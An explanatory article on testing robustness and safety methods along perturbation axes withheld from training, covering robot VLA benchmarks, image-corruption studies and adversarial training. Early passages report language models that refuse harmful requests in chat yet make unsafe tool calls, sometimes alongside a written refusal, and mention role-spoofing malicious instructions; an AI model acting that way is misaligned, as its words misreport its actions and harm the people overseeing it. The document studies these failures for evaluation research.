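# Testing Safety Methods on Kinds of Variation Withheld from Training

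## What does it mean to withhold a perturbation axis from training?

A withheld-axis test checks whether a machine-learning system copes with a kind of change that its training never included. Researchers vary some features of the system's situation during training, keep at least one other feature at its normal value, and vary that feature only in the test. Robotics researchers often run such tests, and researchers who study the safety of language models use versions of them. Nobody can predict every difference between a laboratory and the places where people use a system, so evidence about how systems handle unpredicted changes would be valuable.

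A robot experiment shows the basic pattern. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught a mobile robot to pick up objects such as drink cans and bags of chips. During training they randomly altered the brightness, contrast and colour of the camera images. The camera sits in the robot's head, which kept one fixed pose in every demonstration. The robot succeeded in 91.7% of trials in familiar conditions and 83.3% under new lighting. When its head was turned to a new angle, it succeeded in only 45.8%, although the task was the same. The trial counts were small, and camera movement was not completely withheld, because training also cropped the images at random, which imitates a slight movement of the camera.

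For language models, adding tools is a change comparable to moving the camera. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how five models responded to matched harmful requests in ordinary chat and with tools, such as functions for placing a trade or changing a student's grade. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. With tools, each model made unsafe tool calls for some of the requests it had refused in chat, from 10% to 52% of them depending on the model.

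Gupta and colleagues used finished models, so they did not control what the developers had put into training. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) controlled one stage of training in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They further trained seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and on 80 harmless exchanges. The added data contained no tool calls. Then they gave the models a web-retrieval tool and 296 other harmful requests. Harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in the three models that still used the tool normally for harmless requests. The training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four, so any drop in their harmful calls is weak evidence about refusal. The researchers ran this training once per model and treat the result as a pilot.

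### The basic terms

A *perturbation* is a controlled change that a tester makes to a system's input, instructions, body or surroundings to see whether the system still behaves as intended. Turning a robot's head and dimming the lights are both perturbations. A *perturbation axis* is a group of perturbations that change the same kind of thing. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) puts lighting on an axis of image changes and camera pose on a separate viewpoint axis.

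Grouping variations into axes is a human judgement, and people do it differently. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that changes only the robot's hardware and set-up, has separate axes for turning the scene camera, moving it, and changing how the wrist camera is mounted. The finer division seems justified, since robots in the simulation benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) tolerated a displaced external camera better than a displaced wrist camera.

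*Severity* is how far a condition lies along an axis from the normal value. Cui and colleagues use five levels per axis, which run from 2 to 25 degrees for camera orientation. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) divides each offset by a fixed scale for that parameter, so that offsets in degrees and centimetres can be compared. For *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead ran four models and sorted the test conditions into five levels by how well the models did. Unlike in *LIBERO-RIG*, where a top-level condition is far from normal, a top-level condition in *LIBERO-Plus* is one on which those four models did badly, though another model might not.

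A *seen axis* is one along which the training data varied. A *withheld axis* is one the designers deliberately kept at its normal value in training and varied only in the test. A *safety method* is any training step, filter or constraint meant to prevent harmful behaviour or unsafe failure. *ShieldVLA* (2026), for example, trains a robot to avoid unsafe events and measures both a running safety cost and the success rate in its tests. Many robot studies record only success, which is a less reliable measure of safety because a robot can fail to grasp a can without doing any harm.

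Most of the robots in this research run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robot movements. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), such models tend to overfit to the viewpoints in their training data because they work from flat colour images with no information about where the camera is. The usual test bed is LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm. The best open models complete 93% to 98% of its standard episodes. *Homeward* (2026) reports that one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, had a success rate of only 62.5% across 1,599 versions with a changed camera view, and 22.0% under the largest shifts.

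Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to act as its developer intends. It works mainly on written answers, as both Nawal and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues point out. A model that uses tools also produces tool calls, which may not match its written answers. In tests Nawal and colleagues ran before their refusal training, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

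### Notation, and a way to measure transfer

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply a formal framework. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and "zero-shot" means that the system gets no further training in the new setting. They describe each situation by a *context* that stays constant during one attempt at the task. Where the tester controls the individual features, the context is a list of factors:

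c = (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ)

Here c₁ might be the brightness of the light and c₂ the angle of the camera. In the simplest withheld-axis design, training varies c₁ from dim to bright and fixes c₂ at its normal value, and the test returns c₁ to normal and varies c₂. One axis can take up several entries. A camera's position, for example, needs a distance and two angles.

Kirk and colleagues define the *generalisation gap* as performance on the training contexts minus performance on the test contexts. They warn against relying on it alone, because a policy (the learned rule that turns observations into actions) that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero. For judging a method, it is more informative to compare two systems under the same perturbation, one with the method and one without. Let S₀(a) be the success rate of the untreated system on axis a, at some stated severity, and S₁(a) the success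 rate of the treated system. The gain on that axis is

g(a) = S₁(a) − S₀(a)

Averaging g(a) over the seen axes gives the seen gain, G_seen. Averaging it over the withheld axes gives the withheld gain, G_withheld. The ratio of the two is

r = G_withheld / G_seen

Suppose a team trains a robot against changes in lighting and in instruction wording, and withholds camera angle. The success rates below are invented.

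| Axis | In training | Untreated | Treated | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | varied | 60% | 84% | 24 |
| Instruction wording | varied | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| Camera angle | fixed | 40% | 46% | 6 |

The seen gain is (24 + 16) / 2 = 20 points, the withheld gain on the camera axis is 6 points, and the ratio is 6 / 20 = 0.3. If the team gave both robots the same amount of training, so that they differ only in the perturbed data, the 6 points are *transfer*, which is improvement on a withheld axis caused by training on seen axes.

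The ratio alone can mislead. A worse method that gains only 10 points on the seen axes and the same 6 on the camera has a ratio of 0.6, twice as high. The treated success rate can mislead too. If the team had withheld background colour, and the untreated robot had scored 93% there and the treated one 94%, the 94% would look impressive even though the method had gained only one point. That axis has little *headroom*, which is the loss it causes in the untreated system and therefore the most a method could recover. Readers therefore need both gains and the untreated scores.

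The ratio of unseen to seen gains can vary widely between models trained with the same method. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three VLA models on noisy images and instructions and reserved some types of noise for evaluation. The headline gains on seen and unseen types were 12.60 and 7.77 points for OpenVLA (a ratio of about 0.62), 14.48 and 13.81 for OpenVLA-OFT (0.95), and 16.49 and 5.58 for a model named π₀ (0.34). These ratios are rough, because the gains for OpenVLA, at least, are maxima, and the paper is not quite consistent about which types were held out. It describes role spoofing, a kind of malicious instruction, both as held out for evaluation and as part of the second phase of text training.

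### Four tests that look alike

Whether a test involves a withheld axis depends on the training data as much as on the test. For example, four robots with different training histories might face the same test condition, a camera moved 15 degrees around the table. All four start from the same images.

Robot A trained with camera angles drawn at random between 0 and 20 degrees. A test at 15 degrees is a new sample from that range, so success is evidence that A did not simply memorise its training scenes. Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, uses the same kind of test. The standard procedure trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range of levels from the same generator.

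Robot B trained at exactly 0, 10 and 20 degrees. The test angle falls between these values, so success means that B can interpolate between the viewpoints it trained on. Kirk and colleagues consider interpolation likely to be the easiest case when a factor has a natural order, as angles do.

Robot C trained between 0 and 10 degrees, so the test is beyond its trained range. Its training data did at least show how the picture changes as the camera moves. The claim is that what C learned about that change still holds outside the trained range. This claim weakens as the test moves farther from that range, so success at 15 degrees is poor evidence of how C will do at 50. A wider trained range should help, even when the test value lies outside it.

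Robot D trained under many kinds of light, but with the camera at 0 degrees in every episode. Camera angle is a withheld axis only for D. Nothing in its robot data showed that the camera could move, so its trained range of angles has a width of zero. If D succeeds at other angles, the ability came from elsewhere, perhaps from the lighting variation or the internet images used before robot training. Kirk and colleagues see "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values" from standard reinforcement learning, and think such cases call for prior knowledge or built-in assumptions.

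If all four robots score 80%, their scores support four different claims, and only D's bears on axes that training left out. This is a practical reason to follow the advice in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, that tests of generalisation should specify what changes, by how much, and what training covered. The robot tests in *ShieldVLA* replaced the usual obstacle or scene colour with purple, teal and dark green, three colours that did not occur in training. Colour was a withheld axis only if training kept to one colour scheme. If training used several, the tests covered new values on a seen axis.

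A test can also combine new samples with a new axis. Nawal and colleagues used 296 new harmful requests, and the tool was a new axis, so a model had to handle both to avoid a harmful call. Unfamiliar combinations are a separate case. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is new, but neither factor is withheld, because training varied both.

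### The inference

People who run withheld-axis tests usually want to learn about more than the withheld axis. *RoboAug* (2026) presents a training method that varies the backgrounds in robot images but never synthesises new lighting. Across 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions, it was more stable than a rival method, GenAug, and on one task it had a success rate of 0.75 against GenAug's 0.30. The paper suggests that the method improves robustness to changes in illumination. This is a modest conclusion supported by the right type of evidence, although comparing the two methods does not show how much RoboAug improves on a policy trained without either.

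A claim of general robustness goes further. The argument is that because the method worked on an axis withheld from training, it should also work on axes nobody has thought of. This assumes that success on the withheld axis shows the model learned something broader than how to handle the axes in its training data, and that this broader ability also covers the unforeseen axes.

A withheld axis may be the closest stand-in a tester can get for a change that no engineer has imagined, because the robot has practiced with neither. Robot D, for example, had no practice with a moved camera. But its designers had thought of that change and had a name for it and a setting in the simulator, which leaves open how well a few chosen axes represent the ones nobody has imagined.

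Kirk and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions about how the situations are related, improving generalisation in general is an underspecified goal, and gains in some settings could come with losses in others. Anyone who draws the inference therefore needs a reason to think that whatever helped on the withheld axis will also help elsewhere. One such reason would be that lighting variation taught the robot to attend to the object instead of the whole picture. *Physical AI* takes the strict view that claims of generalisation must match the shifts tested. On that view, D's success at 15 degrees supports a claim about cameras moved by 15 degrees, not about untested changes.

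## Does training against one kind of perturbation protect against another?

Training against one kind of perturbation sometimes protects against another, sometimes makes no difference, and sometimes leaves the system worse off. The clearest evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers began in the late 2010s to withhold certain image corruptions from training and use them only in tests. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards, so the exact figures are outdated, but the reasons why protection did or didn't carry over apply more generally.

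### An early failure

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Networks trained on pictures with a single kind of distortion beat human observers by a wide margin on that distortion. On other distortions, this training slightly improved accuracy in a few cases and reduced it in others.

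Two of the distortions look very similar to people. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

More variety in training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two noises. Both networks did well on everything they had trained on, but under the missing noise they recognised only about 11% to 14% of the pictures. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so training on the other distortions achieved very little of the possible improvement. The task was feasible, since people coped better than ordinary networks with most of the distortions, including many they had surely never seen.

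### ImageNet-C and its rule

A year later, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) standardized this kind of test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation).

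Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on the 15 corruptions, and should state clearly if they did, because training on them directly would lead people to overestimate how robust a network is. They may train with other distortions, as well as the usual cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions, one per group, that researchers can use to check their settings.

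Hendrycks and Dietterich expected better scores on ImageNet-C to indicate general gains in robustness, since its corruptions are numerous and diverse. This treats robustness to withheld kinds of variation as evidence of robustness to unforeseen ones. The benchmark's rule against training on its test corruptions only partly protects this inference, because it excludes corruptions by name. For example, it explicitly permits training on uniform noise, while the test includes Gaussian noise, which also shifts every pixel at random. How much this matters depends on how far training on one noise carries over to other corruptions, and the 2018 results suggest that it hardly does.

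### Milder noise did carry over

Later work, however, found some protection against other kinds of perturbation. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) gave a network already trained on ImageNet further training with Gaussian noise on half of the images. Its accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that are not noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The untreated network did not get the extra training, but more training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy on clean images stayed at about 76%.

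Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used far more severe noise. In their own experiments, the benefit depended heavily on the amount of noise and peaked at a particular level.

The transfer was real but small. Average accuracy on all 15 corruptions rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, which implies that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from roughly 27% to 59%. Accuracy on the other 12 corruptions rose by 4.8 points, about 15% of the roughly 32-point gain on noise.

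Another kind of training, adversarial training, lowered the scores. In this method, a network learns from images with small changes that an algorithm has computed to make it fail. On the 12 non-noise corruptions, an adversarially trained network scored 32.0%, about ten points below the ordinary network. Part of the drop reflects a general loss of accuracy, since the adversarially trained network also did much worse on clean images (60.5% against 75.2%). But accuracy fell especially sharply under fog and changes in contrast, which a general loss does not explain.

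### A model with two inputs

A very small model shows how training on one axis can make another one worse. Suppose that a system must predict a number y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and that in normal data both inputs equal y. Its prediction is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. Many training methods favour small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.5, 0.5). With these weights, an error of 1 in either input shifts the prediction by 0.5.

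Now suppose that the designers worry about x₁ and penalise the system for being sensitive to it. Let k be the strength of the penalty. Training then minimises

(1 + k)w₁² + w₂², with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The solution is w₁ = 1/(2 + k) and w₂ = (1 + k)/(2 + k). Without a penalty this gives (0.5, 0.5) again. A penalty of k = 2 gives (0.25, 0.75), and as k grows the weights approach (0, 1).

| Test condition | Cost before training | Cost after training with a very strong penalty |
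|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 0 |
| Error of size 1 in x₁ (seen axis) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error of size 1 in x₂ (withheld axis) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Performance has improved by 0.5 on the seen axis and worsened by 0.5 on the withheld axis. A test on normal data would not detect either change, because both versions are perfect there. The training worked as intended, shifting the system's reliance from the perturbed input to x₂, which looked safe only because the designers never disturbed it.

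Penalising both inputs equally brings the weights back to (0.5, 0.5). No choice of weights removes both errors, because the weights have a fixed total and lowering one raises the other. Real networks have many more inputs, so the trade-off need not be as strict.

### The same trade-off in real networks

Photographs contain overlapping evidence too. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) separated images into low frequencies (broad, gradual changes in brightness) and high frequencies (fine detail). Networks that received only low frequencies still classified more than 30% of ImageNet pictures correctly, although the pictures looked like blobs of colour. Networks that received only high frequencies classified more than 50% correctly, using detail that people can barely see. A network can therefore rely on either kind of evidence,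 as the small model can rely on x₁ or x₂.

Gaussian noise is more concentrated in fine detail (high frequencies) than natural images are, while fog and changes in contrast mostly disturb the broad pattern (low frequencies). Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the lowest ones. When they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, a normally trained network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

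Training on one perturbation can make a network less accurate on another, even when the two match on a sensible measure of similarity such as average frequency profile. Yin's team trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency profile as the benchmark's fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity, including from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest.

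Broader training reduced the trade-off. AutoAugment, which mixes many image transformations, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions that Yin's team tried. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added perturbations from across the frequency range to training, which greatly reduced errors across that range. Its test perturbations were of the same type, though, so the result is evidence that training across an axis improves robustness along that axis, but it provides little evidence about axes left out of training.

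### How hard to train

The strength of the training matters as well as its type. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks and tested them against attacks absent from their training. The most common form of adversarial training limits how far any one pixel may change. The six test attacks included warping the image and adding computed patterns of fog or snow.

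The scores below compare a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the network did as well as the best network trained against the attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on clean images | Score on the trained attack | Mean score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
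| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every adversarially trained network beat the untrained one on the unforeseen attacks, so the protection transferred a good deal. But when the pixel change used in training rose from 4 to 16, the score on the attack used in training rose by 17 points while the score on the others fell by almost 5. A team that tested only on the training attack would have picked the network that did worse on the others. Kang and colleagues read the fall as a sign that strong training fits the one attack at the expense of the rest, although the loss of accuracy on clean images probably contributes.

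The choice of training attack also mattered. Training on an attack that limited the overall size of the change, instead of the change to each pixel, raised the mean score on unforeseen attacks to 50.7. Training on both attacks together took twice the computing power and reached only 50.9, so adding another attack was an inefficient way to protect against more kinds of attack.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), contains a clearer case of harm. Training networks against strong warping generally raised their accuracy against it but lowered their accuracy against all four other types of attack. The group advises testing each attack over a wide range of sizes, because a network can look well protected against small versions of an attack it wasn't trained on and fail against large ones.

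### Similarity predicts most of the benefit

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked why some training methods did so well on ImageNet-C while obeying its rule against training on the test corruptions. In one experiment, they trained networks on overlaid copies of an image, each altered by a simple transformation. Geometric changes, such as sliding the image sideways, made the networks much better at recognising pictures with motion blur, while colour changes brought no gain. The training did not include motion blur as such, but several shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look very much like a blur.

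To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran images through a network before and after a transformation and recorded the average shift in its last hidden layer. Call this shift f. The distance between a training method A and a corruption C is then

d(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

Here a is one of 100,000 sampled training transformations, and the mean runs over samples c of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training example instead of the average one because even a few similar examples help a lot. In a test with impulse noise, errors stayed low until the share of that noise in training was almost zero.

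The team then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks with closer training examples tended to make fewer errors. Brightness was an exception.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that are less like the perturbations used in training. Mintun's team built a second benchmark from ten corruptions very different from those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted it to be about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. The gains below are reductions in error compared with that network.

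| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on dissimilar corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple transformations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet (photographs repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AutoAugment (a learned set of transformations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. The comparison slightly breaks ImageNet-C's rule, since Patch Gaussian trains on a form of noise that the benchmark includes. Still, the ImageNet-C results alone would not show which method had the broader benefit. The dissimilar corruptions do not seem to be harder in general, because five robust networks that do not depend mainly on such augmentations showed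 no consistent decline on them.

### When to expect transfer

These results suggest two situations in which training on one axis should help on another. In the first, both perturbations disturb the same internal features, which are the quantities a network computes from its input on the way to an answer. Suppose that, in the small model, a new perturbation raises x₁ by a and x₂ by b, both positive. The resulting error is (a + b)/2 before training and b after it, so training against errors in x₁ helps whenever b is smaller than a, that is, when the new perturbation mainly disturbs the input that the system has learned to ignore. Shifted copies and motion blur seem to be a real example of two perturbations that disturb the same features.

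In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a VLA robot model that succeeded 48.5% of the time with new camera positions. They left the model unchanged and added one correction, which rescales and shifts its visual features by fixed amounts and has only about 4,000 adjustable numbers. Success rose to 87.1%. Much of the damage from moving the camera was therefore a fairly regular displacement of the features, and a second perturbation that displaced them in the same way might respond to the same correction. But Li and colleagues fitted the correction to a demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint, so camera position was not a withheld axis and the result is about quick adaptation.

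Transfer can also occur when training teaches a rule that covers both axes. The small model could have a third input, x₃, that also equals y in normal data. During training, large errors affect either x₁ or x₂, never both at once, and never affect x₃. A system that outputs the median (the middle value) of the three inputs makes no mistakes in training. It will also be correct when only x₃ has an error, because the other two inputs still equal y.

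### Why there is no guarantee

A system that copies x₃ also makes no mistakes in training. When x₃ later has an error of size 1, the copying system is wrong by 1, while the median system is still right. Both fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces depends on the learning method and the network's design. A test with errors in x₃ alone would distinguish them, but it would not reveal that the median fails if two inputs go wrong in the same way.

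The same problem arises for any factor that training never varies, because many systems will behave identically on all the training data but differently once that factor changes. Kirk and colleagues describe this as underspecification, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Rusak and colleagues summarise a result by Tramèr and Boneh, who constructed a simple classification task in which robustness to small changes in every pixel provably does not transfer to rotations and shifts of the image, or the other way round.

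Such proofs do not show that broad robustness is impossible. Geirhos and colleagues discuss the "no free lunch" theorem, under which doing better on some inputs means doing worse on others. They reply that they care only about natural images with distortions, which are a small part of all possible inputs, and that people do well on many distortions at once.

A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the axes, such as that the new perturbation moves a network's features in a direction that training has already covered. Mintun's distance is a way to check such an assumption, and it works fairly well for most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. It can still fail, and the fog experiment shows that a plausible measure of similarity can be misleading. Mintun's distance also requires samples of the corruption, so it can't be used for perturbations that nobody has thought of.

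## How do benchmark designers choose which axes to withhold?

Patch Gaussian did well on one set of withheld corruptions and gained little on another, so the choice of what to withhold can determine how robust a method appears. Usually, benchmark designers decide what the test varies, and method developers decide which of those axes to leave out of training. ImageNet-C came with a rule about what to leave out, but most of the robot benchmarks discussed here only list test axes, and method developers can pick which ones to withhold.

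### Deriving axes from a taxonomy

Gao and colleagues' taxonomy, STAR-Gen, classifies changes to a robot's task by how they affect the inputs and outputs of its policy, which receives camera images and a written instruction and produces actions. A change is *visual* if it alters the initial images, *semantic* if it alters the instruction, and *behavioural* if an expert would have to act differently to succeed. A change can be more than one of these, so there are seven categories, one for each combination. Gao and colleagues divide these into 22 axes.

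| What the change affects | Number of axes | Example for the task "put carrot on plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 4 | The table has a new colour |
| Instruction | 5 | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Actions | 2 | The carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Images and actions | 5 | The carrot starts in another place |
| Instruction and actions | 4 | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Images and instruction | 1 | An object has a new colour, and the instruction names it |
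| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

The seven categories' main advantage is that they leave few gaps. Any change that matters to such a policy should alter its images, its instruction or the actions it needs to take, so a designer can check which categories a test misses.

The categories also help a designer find an axis unlike those in training. When Gao and colleagues compared several models, success rates on pairs of visual axes had an average correlation of 0.84, while the average for pairs from different categories was 0.02. Success on a withheld visual axis is therefore weak evidence about a behavioural one. Axes in the same category were not always correlated, since the instruction-only axes had an average correlation of −0.07 with one another. All these figures come from only a few models.

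The list of 22 axes is less settled than the seven categories. Gao and colleagues call it "empirically derived" because they drew it from problems that earlier researchers had identified, and they expect others to add to it. For example, no axis covers a robot whose motors respond too strongly to every command. That fault belongs in the actions-only category because the robot needs different actions, but the two axes there cover only hidden properties of objects and of the scene.

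Gao and colleagues also tabulated which of 17 axes appear in 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy papers. Twelve of the 15 vary object positions, and six vary the camera viewpoint. Only three rephrase the instruction, and only one, VLABench, includes instructions that require knowing what people use an object for. A designer who picked axes by popularity would therefore rarely test language.

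Designers who have a taxonomy still have to choose among its axes. The team's own real-robot benchmark covers 13 of the 22 axes, because some axes did not suit its tasks and because trials on real robots take a long time.

### Following earlier benchmarks

Fei and colleagues reviewed existing test suites before choosing seven dimensions for LIBERO-Plus: object layout, background, lighting, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions, and image noise. This approach makes results easier to compare across benchmarks, and it favours axes that other researchers have already chosen to test.

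Reusing axes from earlier benchmarks also carries over whatever their designers missed. Cui and colleagues compared five earlier benchmarks, including LIBERO-Plus, and found that none varied the wrist camera, the calibration between camera and arm, how strongly the arm carries out commands, or the rate of the control loop. Convenience is a likely reason for these omissions. Fei's team, which built LIBERO-Plus, could produce all seven of its dimensions by editing scene files, simulator settings, instructions or images.

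*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) selects factors from the literature by an explicit rule. At least two earlier studies must report the factor, and it must act through an identifiable visual, spatial or control pathway. The resulting benchmark has 11 factors with 33 adjustable attributes. The rule excludes the peculiarities of a single laboratory, but also any newly discovered problem until a second team has studied it.

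Practical limits can also determine which kinds of variation are withheld from training. Fei's team also built a training set of more than 20,000 successful simulated runs, with added distractor objects and varied backgrounds, lighting, cameras, instructions and image noise. The team left out changes to the position of target objects because automatically generated movements were not reliable enough. The set also has no altered starting poses for the robot, perhaps for the same reason.

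Most of the changes in the training set don't affect which movements are correct, so recorded movements can often be reused, but moving the target requires new ones. Anyone who trains only on this set therefore withholds the axes that require new behaviour, whether or not those are the axes they most want to learn about.

### Screening by difficulty

A test that every model passes or every model fails can't separate good methods from bad ones, so many designers first run models on their candidate conditions to screen them. Fei's team generated 14,000 candidate tasks, 2,000 per dimension, then removed those that all or most of its baseline models solved and balanced the rest across subtypes. The final set of 10,030 tasks includes 1,599 of the camera tasks but only 1,076 of the background tasks. The remaining background tasks are presumably harder than a random sample, so the benchmark probably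 exaggerates how much an ordinary change of background hurts performance.

Xiao and colleagues used a more elaborate screen because they wanted to test several perturbations at once and could not run every combination. They first ran 12 models without perturbations and chose the best two, π₀.₅ and DeepThinkVLA, as reference models. They then tried 268 perturbation settings one at a time on 18 scenarios of varied difficulty to find those that lowered the reference models' scores most. They built candidate combinations from these settings and discarded any on which both reference models scored zero.

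To choose among the rest, they calculated how much of its normal performance each reference model lost. Call the two losses D₁ and D₂, each between 0 and 1. Apart from a tiny correction that avoids division by zero, the score of a combination is their harmonic mean:

H = 2 / (1/D₁ + 1/D₂)

The smaller loss dominates this average. Losses of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18, while losses of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. The procedure therefore favours combinations that hurt both models over those that hurt mainly one. It produced three combinations, the largest of which changes eight things, including the size of the target object, the background and the direction of the light.

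One weakness is that the result depends on the reference models. With images rotated by 30 degrees, π₀.₅ and DeepThinkVLA differed by 40.6 percentage points in the share of normal performance they kept, so another pair of models could well have led to other combinations. The screen also favors combinations that harm performance. The 12 models kept on average only 9.3% of their normal performance under the chosen combinations, but this figure is a poor guide to how they would cope with a typical mixture of disturbances.

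Cui and colleagues measured the bias that a filter can introduce. To check that the task was still possible, they had planned to count some kinds of condition only if a simple scripted controller could solve them. Thirty groups of test episodes failed this check, but an audit found that at least one of the evaluated models could handle 29 of them. Excluding the 30 groups had raised the average scores by about one percentage point, helped the less robust models most, and reversed the order of two models on one axis. The team dropped the filter and counted every condition.

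Cui and colleagues removed one whole axis, the delay between a command and the arm's movement. In a pilot, a delay of 400 milliseconds cut one model's success from 97% to 1%, the largest drop from any fault they tried. But software that waits for the arm to settle and then plans again can fix the problem without any change to the model, so they concluded that the axis tested the surrounding software. Removing it seems right for a benchmark that compares models, though someone deciding whether a complete robot is safe would want it included.

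### Searching for failures

A designer can also let an algorithm look for the conditions that break a policy. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, did this with the shapes of objects. Their method places movable points on a digital model of an object, such as a bottle, and fixes other points so that the object keeps its general form. It shifts the movable points at random, bends the surface smoothly to fit, and has the robot policy handle the new shape in simulation. It then keeps the shapes on which the policy did worst, alters some of their points again, and repeats the cycle. In symbols, it looks for

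θ* = argmin J(π, D_θ(M)), with D_θ(M) in G(M)

where M is the original object, D_θ(M) is the object after the deformation θ, J is the success of the policy π, and G(M) is the set of shapes that remain plausible.

Across 22 household objects, the search reduced a grasping policy's success by an average of 76% relative to the original shapes. Success still fell by 58% when Goel and colleagues allowed only small deformations. The failures also occurred outside simulation. The team 3D-printed two deformed versions of a plug, and a real robot's success at inserting it fell from 90% with the original to 22.5% with one version and 55% with the other, with 40 trials per shape.

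The search can find weaknesses that no person would think of, but only along an axis that a person has chosen. Goel and colleagues chose to vary shape, and people also decided what counted as plausible. Because the search selects shapes that defeat the policy, its results don't show how often a robot would fail on ordinary objects. The shapes are also specific to one policy, so if a team finds shapes that defeat the untreated policy and then tests a treated policy on them, the treated policy may look better only because it fails on different shapes. A second search, against the treated policy, would make the comparison fairer.

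Failures found this way often go into training. Goel and colleagues retrained the plug policy on each of two failure shapes, and its success in simulation rose from 25% to 88% on one and from 45% to 94% on the other. They tested it on the same shapes, so nothing was withheld. Goel's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), presents a generator that produces failure shapes in seconds instead of hours. It reports that training on them improved grasping of objects left out of training by up to 30% on a real robot, compared with training on the original shapes alone. Shape still varied during training, so this test withheld particular objects rather than the whole axis.

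### Real faults and unknown scenarios

Designers can also take axes from maintenance logs, repair records and incident reports. These describe problems that really happened, and they can show how large and how frequent a disturbance is. In 2007, for example, the US road-safety agency sorted police-reported crashes into 37 typical pre-crash situations to support work on crash-avoidance systems.

Robot benchmarks rarely go this far. Cui and colleagues chose faults that robot operators would recognise, such as bumped cameras and worn gripper pads, but they do not claim that their severity levels match drift measured on real robots. Records are also biased, because people report dramatic failures more reliably than near misses. A new type of robot has no records yet.

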